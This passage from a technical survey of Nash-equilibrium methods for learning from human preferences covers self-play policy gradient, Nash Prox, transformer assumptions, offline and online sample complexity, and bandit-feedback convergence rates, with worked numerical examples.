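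In practice, each term of the loss uses three responses, two drawn from the uniform distribution and one from the opponent. An annotator compares each of the first two with the opponent's response, and the difference between the two outcomes replaces the difference in margins without changing the expected gradient. This separates the responses being adjusted from the opponent, which is not possible with INPO's pairs, but it requires two comparisons instead of INPO's one.

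If the pairs came from the current policy instead, the factor $\rho(y)$ would be $\pi_t(y)$, and the update to a rare response would be tiny. When a winning response starts with probability $p$, exact updates make it common in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/p)$, but gradient steps on the policy's own samples need a number proportional to $1/p$. For $p=10^{-6}$, $\log(1/p)$ is about 14 and $1/p$ is a million.

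However, uniformly sampled text is gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues aim for a uniform distribution over meaningful responses. They approximate it by sampling from the current policy, keeping only the ten most likely options at each token and setting the temperature to 2. This temperature replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 end up at 0.75 and 0.25.

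This is still far from uniform over long responses. If we ignore the rescaling at each token, a response that is $e^{100}$ times as likely as another under the policy is still $e^{50}$ times as likely in the sample, so the factor $\rho(y)$ varies enormously.

The equivalence also assumes a separate score for each response. A gradient step on a network's weights changes the scores of related responses together, even with uniform samples. EGPO's single-step form avoids the error from leaving an inner loop unfinished, but its convergence theorem covers only tabular policies. Zhou and colleagues list extensions to log-linear policies and function approximation as future work.

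### Self-play policy gradient

Tiapkin and colleagues start from the network's parameters $\theta$ and ask when ordinary gradient training reaches the regularized equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent $\mu$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ should minimize

$$J(\theta;\mu)=\mu^\top P\pi_\theta+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. Self-play policy gradient sets the opponent to the current policy, takes one gradient step, and then updates the opponent to match:

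$$\theta_{t+1}=\mathcal T(\theta_t-\gamma_t g_t).$$

Here $g_t$ estimates the gradient of $J(\theta;\pi_t)$ at $\theta_t$, $\gamma_t$ is the step size in parameter space, and $\mathcal T$ is an optional correction, such as clipping the parameters.

To estimate the gradient, the method samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ from the current policy and records $z=1$ if $y$ wins the comparison and $z=0$ otherwise. It then computes

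$$A=\tfrac12-z+\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right],\qquad g=\tfrac12\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\right]A .$$

A descent step raises the probability of $y$ relative to $y'$ when $A$ is negative, for example when $y$ wins and the penalty doesn't outweigh the win. The method clips $A$ to $[-M,M]$ because the log-ratios are unbounded.

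This is online IPO under another name. With $\phi_\theta$ as before and both responses from the current policy, the online IPO loss is the average of

$$\Big(\phi_\theta(y)-\phi_\theta(y')-\frac{z-\frac12}{\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

The expression in parentheses is $A/\beta$, so the gradient for each sample is $4g/\beta$ before clipping. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the expected gradients agree. Because the gradients also agree for each sample, Tiapkin and colleagues can apply a theorem about policy gradients directly to online IPO.

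The function $J$ is generally not convex in $\theta$, so gradient steps could get stuck. Let $S(\pi)$ be half the regularized duality gap, the amount that the best opponent gains in one role. The theorem assumes five conditions:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Small parameter changes cause small policy changes | $\lVert\pi_\theta-\pi_{\theta'}\rVert_1\le G\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$ |
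| The objective is smooth | $\lVert\nabla J(\theta;\mu)-\nabla J(\theta';\mu)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$ |
| The gradient is large wherever the policy is exploitable | $\lVert\nabla J(\theta;\pi_\theta)\rVert_2^2+\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}\ge2m\,S(\pi_\theta)$ |
| The correction never makes the policy more exploitable | $S(\pi_{\mathcal T(\theta)})\le S(\pi_\theta)$ |
| The gradient estimate has little bias, and its noise shrinks with the batch size $B$ | bias at most $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$, variance proportional to $1/B$ |

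The third is an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which takes the place of convexity. It rules out flat regions where the policy is still easy to beat, apart from a slack $\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}$ for equilibrium behavior that the network can't represent. If in addition $\beta m\ge G^2$, exact gradients with a constant step $\gamma\le1/(2L)$ give

$$S(\pi_t)\le\left(1-\frac{\gamma m}{2}\right)^tS(\pi_0)+\frac{3\,\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}}{2m},$$

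so the last policy converges linearly to a floor.

### What the moving opponent costs

The requirement $\beta m\ge G^2$ comes from a mismatch between two gradients. The quantity to reduce can be written as

$$S(\pi_\theta)=\max_\nu\left\{J(\theta;\nu)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}.$$

Its gradient is therefore $\nabla J(\theta;\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the best response to $\pi_\theta$. The algorithm follows $\nabla J(\theta;\pi_\theta)$ instead, with the policy itself as the opponent. The two gradients differ by at most

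$$\frac G2\,\|\nu-\pi_\theta\|_1\le G\sqrt{\frac{S(\pi_\theta)}{2\beta}}\le\frac{G}{2\sqrt{\beta m}}\,\|\nabla J(\theta;\pi_\theta)\|_2 ,$$

where the last step uses the third condition without slack. If $\beta m\ge G^2$, the difference is at most half the length of the gradient that the algorithm follows, so a small enough step always lowers $S$.

This condition is strict even for tables of probabilities. With one score per response, $G^2=1/2$. If the uniform policy over $n$ responses is the equilibrium, $m$ can't exceed $\beta/n$, so the condition requires $\beta\ge\sqrt{n/2}$. The minimum $\beta$ is 1.2 in the three-response game and 71 for 10,000 responses. With $\beta=71$, every equilibrium probability is within about 1.4% of its reference value, so there is almost nothing to learn.

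The condition isn't necessary in general. In the three-response game with a uniform reference, self-play policy gradient has the multiplier

$$\lambda=1-\frac{\gamma\beta}{3}+\frac{i\sqrt3}{18}\gamma$$

near equilibrium, the same as plain mirror descent with step $\gamma/3$. It spirals inward for every positive $\beta$ if the step is small enough. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether some such condition is unavoidable for networks.

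With noisy gradients, their proof also needs batches that grow during training. They analyze each update in two parts: the gradient step improves the policy against the old opponent, and then the new policy becomes the opponent. They bound the harm from this change by $\gamma G\|g\|_2\sqrt{S/(2\beta)}$, where $S$ refers to the new policy. Since $\|g\|_2$ includes the noise, a noisy step appears to move the opponent a long way. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, noise adds an error proportional to $\gamma^2$, which becomes small relative to the progress per step as $\gamma$ shrinks. Here the bound contains an error proportional to $\gamma$, as is the progress per step, so shrinking the step doesn't help. With $\gamma_t$ proportional to $1/(mt)$, the proof therefore increases the batch size in proportion to $t/m$.

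Tiapkin and colleagues consider the growing batches more than a technical artifact, but the formula for $S$ gives a way around them. By that formula, $S$ is a single fixed function of $\theta$, and under the first two conditions its gradient is Lipschitz with constant $\tilde L=L+G^2/(4\beta)$. The usual argument for stochastic gradient descent then applies. With unbiased gradients of variance $\sigma^2/B$, no slack and $\gamma\le1/(2\tilde L)$,

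$$\mathbb E\left[S(\pi_{t+1})\right]\le\left(1-\frac{\gamma m}{2}\right)\mathbb E\left[S(\pi_t)\right]+\frac{\tilde L\gamma^2\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

Zero-mean noise pushes the opponent in random directions, and these pushes cancel to first order. A fixed batch with decaying steps therefore gives an expected error of order $1/T$. The theorem of Tiapkin and colleagues is stronger in another respect because it holds with high probability rather than on average.

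### How many comparisons it takes

For a single prompt and a table of softmax scores, Tiapkin and colleagues reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ in $S$ with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ updates and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ comparisons, up to logarithms. The number of comparisons grows faster because batch sizes increase with $t$ and total about $T^2$. With many prompts and a suitable network, the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates and $\varepsilon^{-4}$ comparisons. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 comparisons for the single-prompt table and 100 million for the network.

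The gap between the two settings comes from clipping. A small clipping limit $M$ biases the gradient, but a large one lets a few samples with huge log-ratios dominate. The required $M$ depends on the smallest reference probability, $p_{\min}(x)$, for each prompt $x$. With one prompt, $M$ only has to grow like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With many prompts, the theorem assumes only that $\log^2(1/p_{\min}(x))$ has a finite average, and $M$ has to grow like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

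If $1/p_{\min}(x)$ itself has a finite average, the count for many prompts also drops to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. This stronger assumption is of little use for language models because, with $10^{500}$ possible responses, $1/p_{\min}(x)$ is at least $10^{500}$, whereas $\log^2(1/p_{\min}(x))$ could be as low as 1.3 million.

The fixed-batch argument above would lower the expected counts to order $\varepsilon^{-1}$ for one prompt and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for many. All of these orders omit constants, which depend on $\beta$, $m$ and the reference policy.

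### A second anchor

To remove the lower bound on $\beta$, Tiapkin and colleagues put self-play policy gradient inside a proximal-point method, a technique that dates back to Martinet (1970). Each outer step $k$ solves a game with an additional penalty for leaving the previous policy $\pi_k$:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\left\{V_\beta(\pi,\pi')-\frac\beta\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)+\frac\beta\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_k)\right\}.$$

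In this method, $\eta$ is the step size relative to the penalty, so $\eta/\beta$ corresponds to the step size in earlier sections. Unlike COMAL, which replaces the reference at each outer step, the method keeps the original reference throughout, and its target is still the regularized equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$.

The two penalties merge into one. The inner game is an ordinary regularized game with penalty strength and reference

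$$\lambda=\beta\left(1+\frac1\eta\right),\qquad\tilde\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta/(1+\eta)}\,\pi_k(y)^{1/(1+\eta)} .$$

Self-play policy gradient therefore requires $\lambda m\ge G^2$, where $m$ is now defined for the inner game. A small enough $\eta$ makes $\lambda$ as large as necessary, however small $\beta$ is.

If the inner solution were exact, the outer steps would satisfy

$$\left(\beta+\frac\beta\eta\right)\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{k+1})\le\frac\beta\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_k),$$

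which is a contraction by $1/(1+\eta)$. An approximate solution leaves a residual. At the exact solution, the gradient of a player's inner objective with respect to its probabilities is the same for every response. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{PP}}$ bound the square of its largest deviation from a constant. Tiapkin and colleagues give up part of the contraction to absorb this error and obtain

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_k)\le\left(\frac1{1+\eta/2}\right)^k\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_0)+\frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{PP}}}{\beta^2}.$$

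For $\beta\le1$, the combined method reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with the same order of numbers of updates and comparisons as before, and it no longer needs a lower bound on $\beta$.

A weak penalty still requires many outer steps, each of which is a training run. In the three-response game at $\beta=0.1$, raising $\lambda$ to 1.2 requires $\eta\approx0.09$, and the first term of the bound then takes 53 steps to shrink tenfold. If the equilibrium is uniform over 10,000 responses, $\eta$ must be about 0.0014, and the same reduction takes about 3,300 steps. Each training run must also be more accurate as $\beta$ falls. A floor of 0.01 requires the gradient to be constant to within 0.007 at $\beta=0.1$ and within 0.0007 at $\beta=0.01$, on a scale where margins are at most 0.5.

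### Nash Prox

Nash Prox is the version that Tiapkin and colleagues use for neural networks. It keeps a second copy of the model, called the target, as the extra anchor, with its own penalty strength $\beta_{\text{target}}=\beta/\eta$. It samples two responses from the current policy and minimizes

$$\left(\ell(y)-\ell(y')-\frac{z-\frac12}{\beta+\beta_{\text{target}}}\right)^2,\qquad \ell(y)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\frac{\beta_{\text{target}}}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)} .$$

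This is the online IPO loss for the inner game. The theorem's version would train for many steps, copy the current weights into the target, and start the next round. Nash Prox instead moves the target slightly after every gradient step:

$$\theta^{\text{target}}_{t+1}=(1-\kappa)\,\theta^{\text{target}}_t+\kappa\,\theta_{t+1} .$$

About $1/\kappa$ gradient steps then count as one outer step. The moving average removes the need to decide when an inner game is finished. In the synthetic experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues set $\beta_{\text{target}}=10\beta$ and reduce $\kappa$ over time according to $\kappa_t=1/(0.3t+1)$. By this rough count, 1,000 gradient steps amount to only 19 outer steps. With $\eta=0.1$, the proven contraction factor would shrink the divergence by about 60% over those steps.

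Even that contraction is not guaranteed for Nash Prox, because the proof requires each inner game to end with a small residual before the anchor moves, and with a moving average no inner game ever ends. The target's weights are also an average of many past weights, which gives a geometric mixture of past policies for a table of scores but can give a policy unlike any of them for a network. Nash Prox loses the linear contraction of the outer steps, the bounds on updates and comparisons, and the proof that any positive $\beta$ works.

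The method may still converge. In the three-response game with a uniform reference, one score per response and very small gradient steps, a small error shrinks to zero under the moving average for every fixed positive $\kappa$ and $\beta$.

### Can the conditions hold for a transformer?

Tiapkin and colleagues verify their conditions for tables of softmax scores and, with many prompts, for a class of networks with two properties. The first, Fisher non-degeneracy, requires every direction in parameter space to change the policy by at least a fixed amount. The second, compatibility, requires that some combination of the network's log-probability gradients approximates the advantage of each response. The error of this approximation goes into the slack $\varepsilon_{\text{PL}}$.

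Transformers violate the first property. An attention layer multiplies a value matrix by an output matrix with no nonlinearity between them, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the policy unchanged. The same is true of the LoRA adapters that Tiapkin and colleagues use in their language-model runs, because they represent a weight update as a product of two small matrices. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality may still hold, since non-degeneracy is sufficient for it but not necessary.

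The inequality itself is harder to satisfy. A model with 4 billion parameters has a gradient with 4 billion entries, while the advantages of 100-token responses form a vector with $10^{500}$ entries. Most patterns of advantages therefore have no effect on the gradient. The inequality can hold with little slack only if training mostly produces advantages that do affect it. That is plausible if similar responses have similar advantages, but nobody has shown it for a language model.

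A policy that has collapsed onto one response is also a problem, because two samples from it are almost always identical, and an identical pair gives a gradient of zero even if another response would easily win. For softmax tables, the correction $\mathcal T$ keeps the parameters in a region where the inequality holds. For transformers, the only correction known to satisfy the fourth condition is to leave the parameters unchanged, which does not exclude collapsed policies.

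The smoothness conditions are more realistic. They don't hold across all possible weights, because the network multiplies weights from different layers together, but they can hold while the weights stay in a bounded region, as they probably do in a short fine-tuning run. Similarly, clipping controls the noise if the log-probability gradients are bounded.

A log-linear policy, which trains only a final layer of weights on a pretrained network's fixed features, comes closest to meeting all the conditions. It has no redundant directions if the features are linearly independent apart from constant shifts, and its slack measures how well those features explain the advantages. For full transformers, the theory gives a reason to expect the second anchor to stabilize training, but it doesn't yet provide a convergence rate.

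## Sample complexity from fixed datasets and from new comparisons

Most of the rates so far assume that each update uses the exact margins $P\pi$ or fresh estimates of them. A developer can instead learn the preference matrix from human comparisons, then solve the learned game by computation alone. The relevant measure of efficiency is then the number of comparisons, not the number of updates. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this approach for a fixed dataset and for comparisons collected during training.

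### Estimating the preference matrix

Suppose the developer has a class $\mathcal P$ of candidate preference matrices, such as those a given neural network can represent. Realizability means that the true matrix $P$ is one of them. Ye and colleagues assume the class is finite, which simplifies the formulas but isn't essential.

Maximum likelihood selects the candidate $\hat P$ that makes the observed outcomes most probable. After $n$ comparisons of pairs $(y_i,y_i')$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

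$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\hat P(y_i,y_i')-P(y_i,y_i')\right)^2\le2\log\frac{|\mathcal P|}{\delta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't grow with $n$, so the mean squared error on the compared pairs falls like $1/n$. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the root-mean-square error after 10,000 comparisons is at most 0.058. Ye and colleagues state the bound without the factor of 2, but their proof only supports the bound with it. Including the factor doesn't change the order of the later bounds.

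The confidence set consists of all candidates whose predictions on the dataset are this close to those of $\hat P$. It contains the true matrix with the same probability, but its members may differ widely on pairs that nobody has compared.

### What a fixed dataset has to cover

When a single agent learns from a fixed dataset, the data need to cover only the best policy, provided the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it assumes the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain. A game requires more coverage because an equilibrium policy has to perform well against every opponent.

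Suppose people have compared $y_1$ with $y_2$ and $y_2$ with $y_3$ many times, but never $y_1$ with $y_3$. In these comparisons, $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and $y_2$ always beats $y_3$. If $y_3$ always beats $y_1$, this is the three-response game, and the equilibrium of the original game is uniform. If $y_1$ always beats $y_3$, the equilibrium policy always chooses $y_1$. More comparisons of the same two pairs can't distinguish these games. The policy $(2/3,1/3,0)$ has a duality gap of $1/3$ in both games, and no policy has a smaller gap in both.

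The same problem arises without a cycle. Suppose $y_2$ always loses to both other responses, and again nobody has compared $y_1$ with $y_3$. Suppose also that either $y_1$ always beats $y_3$ or the reverse, so the winner is the equilibrium. Any response ties with itself, so the data trivially cover the equilibrium played against itself. Yet every policy has a gap of at least $1/2$ in one of the two possible games.

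Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that a dataset must cover each player's equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent, a condition they call unilateral concentration. To show that nothing weaker is enough, they construct two games with two actions per player. The payoffs agree on three of the four action pairs, and the dataset lacks the fourth. Any algorithm then has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games, however large the dataset is. Cui and Du also give a pessimistic algorithm that succeeds whenever the condition holds. Unlike preference games, their two games are not symmetric, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that covering only the equilibrium policy also fails in preference games.

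The condition is demanding when both responses in each comparison come from the same policy. According to *REBEL* (2024), it then amounts, up to a square, to requiring that the policy give every response a reasonable probability. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) says such uniform coverage is rarely possible in practice.

### Pessimism

The offline algorithm of Ye and colleagues fits $\hat P$, builds the confidence set $\hat{\mathcal P}$, and returns the policy with the best worst case over both opponents and candidate matrices:

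$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\min_{Q\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\left\{\pi^\top Q\pi'-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}.$$

In the cyclic example with a missing pair, the confidence set contains both games. With a negligible KL penalty, the algorithm returns the compromise $(2/3,1/3,0)$. A developer who solved only the most likely game might get the policy that always answers $y_1$, which has a gap of 1 if $y_3$ in fact beats $y_1$.

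The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the pairs in the dataset,

$$C=\max_{\pi'}\sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}\frac{\left(\pi_\beta^{*\top}(Q-\hat P)\pi'\right)^2}{\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\mu}\left[(Q-\hat P)(y,y')^2\right]} .$$

The numerator is the disagreement between two candidates about how the equilibrium fares against an opponent, and the denominator is their disagreement on the data. As in the previous section, let $S(\pi)$ be half the regularized duality gap. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

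$$S(\hat\pi)\le4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The proof compares the pessimistic values of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*_\beta$. The true matrix is in the confidence set, so the true payoff of $\hat\pi$ is at least its pessimistic value. Since $\hat\pi$ maximizes the pessimistic value, its value is at least that of $\pi^*_\beta$. The equilibrium's true payoff is never negative, so its pessimistic value is below zero by at most the error of some candidate matrix in the set. The candidates nearly agree on the data, and $C$ converts that agreement into a bound on this error. The data therefore have to cover $\pi^*_\beta$ against all opponents, but they don't have to cover every policy that the algorithm considers.

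$C$ can be finite even when the dataset omits a pair, because it compares predictions rather than probabilities. Suppose every candidate has the form $P(y,y')=f(y)-f(y')$, and half the comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_2$ while the other half are between $y_2$ and $y_3$. The margin between $y_1$ and $y_3$ is then the sum of the two observed margins, and this pair contributes at most 4 to $C$. If the class contains all preference matrices, $C$ is infinite. The additive class covers the missing pair by ruling out cycles, so a developer who expects cycles needs another structure that links comparisons.

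Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide enough coverage for language models. They cite training runs in which the ratio of a response's new probability to its initial probability averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two models from the same family, one of which supplied the other's training data. Probability ratios can therefore be enormous, but $C$ may be much smaller if the preference model generalizes well. With a million candidates, guaranteeing $S\le0.05$ takes about 215,000 comparisons at $C=1$ and $1.5\times10^{16}$ at $C=e^{25}$.

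A refined version of the bound lets the data cover a different opponent, as long as that opponent is almost as strong against $\pi^*_\beta$ under the pessimistic estimate. Pessimism limits the benefit by making poorly covered opponents look strong. If $y_1$ is the true winner in the example, the pessimistic estimate has it always losing to $y_3$. The well-covered $y_2$ always loses to $y_1$, so it can't replace $y_3$.

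### An opponent that explores

When a developer can request new comparisons, the algorithm can fill gaps in coverage itself. The online algorithm of Ye and colleagues works in $T$ batches of $m$ comparisons. In batch $t$ it does the following:

1. It fits $\hat P_t$ to all earlier comparisons.
2. It computes the main policy $\pi_t$, the regularized equilibrium of $\hat P_t$.
3. It chooses an opponent $\pi'_t$, called the enhancer, against which the main policy's win rate is most uncertain.
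4. It collects comparisons between responses from $\pi_t$ and responses from $\pi'_t$.

The uncertainty in step 3 is

$$\Gamma_t(\pi_t,\pi')=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}\frac{\left|\pi_t^\top(Q-\hat P_t)\pi'\right|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_s,\,y'\sim\pi'_s}\left[(Q-\hat P_t)(y,y')^2\right]}} ,$$

with averages over the collected data in place of the expectations. It is large if some candidate agrees with $\hat P_t$ on the past data but disagrees about the proposed match. The constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero.

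The main policy doesn't need to explore. It is an exact equilibrium of $\hat P_t$, so no opponent gains against it in the estimated game. Any gain in the true game must come from errors in $\hat P_t$:

$$S(\pi_t)\le\max_{\pi'}\left|\pi_t^\top(\hat P_t-P)\pi'\right| .$$

Because the enhancer maximizes the uncertainty, the right-hand side is at most $\Gamma_t(\pi_t,\pi'_t)$ times the size of the estimation error on past data, up to constants. If the strongest opponent could still exploit the main policy, the uncertainty for the enhancer would be at least as large as for that opponent, and the next batch would reduce it.

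The eluder coefficient $d$ limits how long this can continue. It is the largest possible value of $\sum_{t=1}^T\min(1,\Gamma_t^2)$ over all sequences of policies, and roughly counts how many times new matches can be surprising in light of the earlier ones. For a class that is linear in $K$ parameters, it grows like $K\log T$. If $T\ge2d$, at least one batch has $\Gamma_t^2\le1/2$. Ye and colleagues therefore use the smallest such $T$, set

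$$m=\frac{18\,T\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ one of the main policies has $S\le\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't say which one, so the algorithm picks a policy with a validation set.

The total number of comparisons is $Tm$, which is proportional to $T^2$. One factor of $T$ is avoidable. The proof bounds the estimation error separately in each batch and adds the bounds, although $\hat P_t$ is fitted to all batches together. Applying the estimation bound to the combined data removes the factor of $T$ from the error. Using $\Gamma_t^2\le d/T$ instead of $1/2$ then gives a total of order

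$$\frac{d\,\log(T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

By this count, splitting the same comparisons into more batches costs more training runs but, apart from logarithms, no more comparisons.

### When the policy explores only by accident

Iterative methods such as INPO also collect new comparisons, but they sample both responses from the current policy. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail when the penalty is weak. In their example, INPO collects $n$ samples per round, and if

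$$4n(T+1)\le\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its duality gap stays above a fixed constant for all $T$ rounds. At $\beta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this covers runs of up to about 900 million samples. At $\beta=0.1$ the condition is never satisfied, so the result says nothing.

Nan and colleagues add an explorer policy that seeks out opponents in poorly covered parts of the game. Their method, ENPO, removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ without training a separate preference model or solving a minimax problem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL penalty makes deliberate exploration unnecessary in principle, but its bound has a constant that is exponential in $1/\beta$.

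The practical enhancer of Ye and colleagues explores much less than the one in their theorem. Finding the most uncertain policy is too hard with neural networks, so they sample four responses from the main policy and keep the winner of a small tournament. This can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most four, so a response that the main policy gives once in a million times would still appear at most four times in a million.

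### The equilibrium oracle

Step 2 of the online algorithm assumes a Nash equilibrium oracle, a procedure that takes a known preference matrix and returns its exact regularized equilibrium. The offline algorithm needs a stronger solver because its opponent also chooses the preference matrix.

The algorithms analyzed in the earlier sections can serve as the oracle for the online algorithm. Once $\hat P_t$ is fixed, they can compute $\hat P_t\pi$ without any new human labels. The oracle's solution needn't be exact, because a policy with $S\le\varepsilon$ in the estimated game adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the bound above. With $\beta=0.1$, exact updates and a step size of 0.91, the corrected gap bound guarantees that EGPO reaches $S\le0.005$ after about 90 updates from the reference. Nash Mirror Prox or magnetic mirror descent could also serve as the oracle.

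These guarantees don't extend to language models. Ye and colleagues approximate the oracle for these models with self-play on the online IPO loss, using the learned preference model as the judge.

For fixed datasets, *Square$\chi$PO* (2025) avoids the harder solver. It fits a preference model, then runs mirror descent in self-play on unlabeled data, with a penalty that combines the KL divergence and the $\chi^2$-divergence. The $\chi^2$-divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favors responses that are rare under the reference. The method requires more coverage than covering one policy, but less than covering all policies.

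### Fixed and new comparisons in the same game

The three-response game shows what each kind of data contributes. Take a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, and aim for $S\le0.05$ with 95% probability.

If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, no new comparisons are needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 960 comparisons per pair, or 2,900 in total, are enough to estimate every margin to within 0.05, and the equilibrium of the estimated game then meets the target. The general theorems require many more. Suppose each margin can take one of 21 values, so that there are 9,261 candidates. The coverage coefficient is $2/3$, and the offline bound requires about 100,000 comparisons. Data on two of the pairs does not help predict the third, so $d$ is at least 3 and $T$ at least 6, and the online theorem requires at least 3.8 million comparisons.

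If a fixed dataset has no comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$, adding more comparisons of the other pairs will not help. An online learner recovers in one batch. If its first estimate has $y_1$ beating $y_3$, the main policy answers $y_1$ about 99% of the time. The only uncertain match for this policy is against $y_3$, so the enhancer always answers $y_3$. The learner detects the cycle after about 1,000 comparisons, and the next main policy is close to uniform.

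A pair that is merely rare causes a similar problem. If the dataset comes from a policy that gives $y_1$ half the time and $y_3$ once in a million times, only one comparison in a million is between the two. Collecting 960 of them takes about a billion comparisons, whereas the enhancer can request them directly.

Exploration still has to be sequential. The enhancer can't search for weaknesses in a policy that doesn't exist yet, and all comparisons in a batch come from the same pair of policies. A developer who can do only two or three training runs may therefore do better with a dataset built to cover many kinds of response.

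### Players who see only their own results

Another line of research studies how fast the last policy can converge when each player learns only by sampling one action per round and observing a noisy payoff. The players are uncoupled if they don't communicate and neither sees the other's actions.

Ordinary methods reach a duality gap of order $t^{-1/2}$ for the average policies after $t$ rounds. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that the last policies of uncoupled players can't converge this fast. The best possible rate is $t^{-1/4}$ if the error is measured by its root mean square, and $t^{-1/3}$ if it is measured by its expected value. Their proof uses games in which the first player's expected losses are

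$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-\epsilon&\tfrac13+\epsilon\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\epsilon$ is small and its sign is unknown. Whatever the sign, the second player should choose each column half the time. Against that policy both rows lose $1/2$ on average, so the first player learns nothing about $\epsilon$, although the first player's own equilibrium policy depends on it.

The first player can learn only while the second player is away from equilibrium. If the second player's probabilities are off by $a$, the expected losses for $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ differ by about $4a\epsilon$, and telling them apart takes on the order of $1/(a\epsilon)^2$ rounds. If both players' errors must shrink like $t^{-r}$, then $a$ and $\epsilon$ are both of order $t^{-r}$, and $t$ rounds are enough only if $t\ge t^{4r}$, which means $r\le1/4$.

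The expected error can fall faster because the players can explore fully in a few rounds and play well in the rest. If they explore with probability $t^{-r}$, they get about $t^{1-r}$ informative rounds. They need about $t^{2r}$ such rounds to reach an error of order $t^{-r}$, so $r\le1/3$.

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that converges at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors, with high probability and in every round. Each player runs mirror descent with a log-barrier penalty, $-\sum_y\log\pi(y)$, in place of the KL divergence. The player estimates the loss of the chosen action by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action, and counts the loss of every other action as zero. This estimate is right on average but can be huge when the action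 is rare. The log-barrier reduces the policy's response to rare actions just enough to keep the effect of each observation bounded. The penalty shrinks roughly like $t^{-1/4}$ and the step size like $t^{-3/4}$, so the players don't need to know in advance how long they will play.

### Why self-play escapes the lower bound

The lower bound doesn't apply to self-play by one model, because the developer generates both responses and knows which pair each comparison involved. Fiegel et al. (2025) note that a player who saw the opponent's actions could estimate every entry of the payoff matrix and recover the rate $t^{-1/2}$, as long as every action keeps appearing often enough.

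Achieving this while also playing well in every round is hard. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a preference game in which $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and ties with $y_3$. Whether $y_3$ is as good a choice as $y_1$ depends on whether $y_3$ loses to $y_2$, and a learner who has stopped playing $y_2$ because it is bad can never find that out.

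Their algorithm always gives every response a positive probability. It groups rounds into epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, it averages each pair's outcomes from the previous epoch and solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty. Rare responses have noisier estimates, but under this penalty a response is rare only if it looks worse than the current policy by a margin large enough to absorb the error. With $k$ responses, the last policy's gap after $t$ rounds is of order $k^2/\sqrt t$ up to logarithms, with high probability. The policy changes only about $\log_2 t$ times, or about 20 times in a million rounds, which would suit language models because every change requires a training run.

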